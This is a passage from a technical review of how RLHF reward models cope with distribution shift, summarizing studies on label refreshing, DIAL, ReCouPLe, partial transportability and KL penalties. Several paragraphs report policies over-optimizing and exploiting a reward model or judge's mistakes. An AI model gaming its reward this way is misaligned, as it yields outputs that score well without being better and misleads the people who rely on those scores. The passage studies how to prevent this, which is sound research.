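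Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. That also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so the improvement wasn't all due to newer labels. But using only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same amount of data as in the first round, also did much better than that round. Gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four.

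Wolf and colleagues found that new labels couldn't always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's responses had become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of responses to learn from. Restarting from the original policy was most reliable, but it discards whatever the policy had learned.

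*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared several schedules for refreshing labels, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. One schedule collected every label on the original policy's responses. Another retrained from scratch after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The last two did much better than the first with the same number of labels.

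Asghari and colleagues' best method also chose which responses to label. It generated 16 responses per prompt and selected for labeling the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the result of using 200,000 labels on the original policy's responses. They project that the reduction in labels would reach a thousandfold at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

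Earlier algorithms that updated frequently improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. With frequent updates, a company would also need annotators available throughout training.

Both studies used a reward model as the annotator and judged the final policies with the same model. Their results therefore show that fresh labels help a learner track a fixed set of judgments, but not whether those judgments still favor correct answers.

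### Making the settings look alike

Labeling new responses is much more expensive than generating them, so some methods use unlabeled text from the target distribution. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early example, adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for the new policy's responses while still fitting the old comparisons. Repeating this improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for three or four rounds, after which its win rate fell. The method favors any difference between two scores, even when the worse response scores higher, so it relies on the old comparisons to get the ranking right.

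*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) takes a more direct approach, called DIAL, which assumes that preferences rest on concepts shared by the source and target settings. A language model turns each prompt and response into a representation, a list of numbers that feeds two outputs. These are a reward, fitted to labeled comparisons from the source, and a critic, trained to distinguish source texts from target texts.

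The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that points from one distribution must move to reproduce the other. Unlike KL divergence, it still measures how far apart the distributions are when they don't overlap. Training alternates between improving the critic and changing the representation to reduce the distance, until the two settings have similar representations.

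To justify this, Wu and Choudhury give the bound

error in target ≤ error in source + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how steeply the score can change. The bound assumes that a single true reward applies in both settings, so it doesn't cover new annotators with other tastes or a new labeling criterion.

DIAL was tested on four kinds of transfer with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The last column shows the same model's results with labels from the target.

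| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers → Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit answers → originals | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 10 labeled safety comparisons → full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments → long student essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

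DIAL did as well on translations, where only the language had changed, as the model trained with target labels. It closed little of the gap on essays, where two simpler methods did slightly better, with correlations of 0.558 and 0.562. A good essay needs qualities that a short argument doesn't have, such as organization over several pages. Making essays look like short arguments can't teach a model to reward those qualities.

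Matching can also erase the feature that people care about. Suppose 80% of the source's answers are accurate, compared with 30% of the target's. A critic can then use accuracy to tell the settings apart. For the representations to match, 80 of every 100 target answers must look accurate. Only 30 of the 100 are accurate, so at least 50 of the 80 that look accurate would be wrong.

This limits the method's use against the shift that training causes. Training is meant to make the policy's answers better than the old ones, and a representation that makes the two sets indistinguishable discards information about that improvement. Matching is safer for a change such as translation, which alters the form of every answer but leaves the mix of good and bad ones about the same.

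### Asking annotators for their reasons

When accuracy and citations always go together, labels can't separate them, but an annotator who writes "the dates are right" can.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on simulated robots with a method called ReCouPLe. In one set of tasks, a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube is always the same color, for example red when the arm picks it up and blue when the arm puts it somewhere. A reward model can therefore fit the labels by learning color instead of size. The test swaps the colors.

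ReCouPLe uses preference labels that each come with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that represents the robot's behavior. ReCouPLe splits each representation into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, and splits the reward the same way. It then trains the first part of the reward to predict which behavior was preferred. The stricter of its two versions penalizes any difference between the two behaviors in the second part of the reward, while the looser one only requires the first part to account for more of the difference than the second.

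After the color swap, an ordinary reward model trained on two tasks chose correctly in 60% of comparisons for picking up a cube, while the strict version of ReCouPLe chose correctly in 82%. For placing a cube, accuracy rose from 82% to 94%. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy at picking up a cube was still 78%. With four tasks in training, though, ReCouPLe lowered accuracy at pulling a cube from 91% to 86%.

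The strict version can also penalize differences that matter. A robot may win a comparison mainly because it grips firmly, even though its speed also matters. If the stated reason is only the grip, the method discourages the reward model from using speed. Hwang and colleagues expect the strict version to work best when a few recurring reasons explain most preferences, and the looser version when there are many reasons.

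In these experiments, a program generated the reasons from the true reward, so they were always relevant. People may not know why they preferred an answer, or may give a respectable reason in place of the real one. An annotator persuaded by confident wording might sincerely write that the answer was accurate. Researchers could run a test on language models using the 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons that come with explanations, but they would need to check the explanations against what changes people's choices.

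### A range in place of a single answer

Even when the old data can't determine how the target's annotators would vote, they may narrow the range of possible results. Suppose 80% of a hospital's readers are nurses, 10% are patients and 10% are pharmacists, but no pharmacist labeled anything in the source. As before, 85% of nurses and 35% of laypeople prefer the shorter answer. Nurses and patients together give it 71.5% of all votes, and pharmacists can add between 0 and 10 percentage points. The shorter answer therefore gets between 71.5% and 81.5% of the vote and wins whatever the pharmacists prefer.

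If the readers were 60% pharmacists, 30% nurses and 10% patients, the range would run from 29% to 89%. This bound is valid but doesn't help the hospital choose an answer.

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim extend this reasoning to any selection diagram. A quantity is partially transportable if the source data and the diagram put an upper limit on its value in the target. To find the limit, they search all the causal models that fit the data and the diagram for the one that gives the highest value. Mechanisms without a selection node must match the source, while the others can change in any way the graph allows. With unlimited data, the search provably finds the lowest limit the assumptions support.

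In one simulation, a classifier that relied partly on an unstable feature had error rates of 1% and 4% in two source domains. Another, which used only a feature with a stable mechanism, had error rates of 3% and 5%. The first did better in both sources, but its error rate could reach 90% in a target domain compatible with the diagram, while the second's is guaranteed to be no more than about 5% in any such domain.

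Jalaldoust and colleagues also studied images of handwritten digits whose color matched the correct label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. In the target, the link between color and label could change. An ordinary classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%. A method designed to find features with the same relation to the label in every source had a worst-case error of 65%, still worse than the 50% expected from guessing. By repeatedly training on the worst setting compatible with the diagram, they reduced the worst-case error to about 25%, the same as for a classifier given only gray images.

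Their procedure had the advantage of a diagram showing that the color mechanism might change. A company that fits a reward model would likewise need to know which features of a response might stop correlating with quality. Without that knowledge, S_Y permits any responses, and the worst-case average error is the reward model's largest error on any single response.

### Limiting how far the policy may move

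A limit on the policy's movement can make that worst case less severe. Suppose a reward model badly misjudges a share p of the old policy's responses. If the KL divergence is at most K, the share q among the new policy's responses has to satisfy

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ K.

With p = 0.5%, a limit of 0.1 nats keeps the share of misjudged responses below about 6%, which may be acceptable. A limit of 1 nat allows about 30%, and a limit of 5.3 nats allows 100%.

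The KL penalty avoids the shift by making the policy produce fewer distant responses. The reward model is no more accurate on those responses than before. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argues for improving the reward itself. It also notes that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty, for example when fixed rules score the answers to reasoning problems.

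A policy that stays close to the old one can't improve much on it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes replacing a fixed limit on distance from the old policy with a method that steers each update toward responses the reward model scores accurately, however far they are from the old policy's responses.

In practice, a penalty weak enough to permit learning may also permit the exploitation it was meant to prevent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained on the verdicts of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with no penalty and with four penalties from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge's verdicts, all the policies exploited the training judge's mistakes to a similar degree. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found in 2022.

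Keeping a policy close to the old one is harmful when the old policy is worse than what training would produce. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which some wrong answers could pass the automatic check on a policy's answers. Training was making those wrong answers less common, but raising the penalty for moving away from the old policy to 0.3 removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

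A KL penalty does little about the other shifts. When tax questions replace everyday chat, the reward model may misjudge even the old policy's answers. When nurses replace contractors, the old policy may already write in a way that nurses dislike.

The reference point doesn't have to stay at the original policy, but the evidence on moving it is mixed. Moving it accounted for most of the two-stage gain in the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, while Wolf and colleagues got their best results by returning to the original policy every round. The results may differ because the policies had already drifted different distances from the original. Ackermann and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in that experiment and Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, although their rewards may not be on the same scale. If a policy has already learned to exploit its reward model, moving the reference to that policy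 penalizes later training for departing from it.
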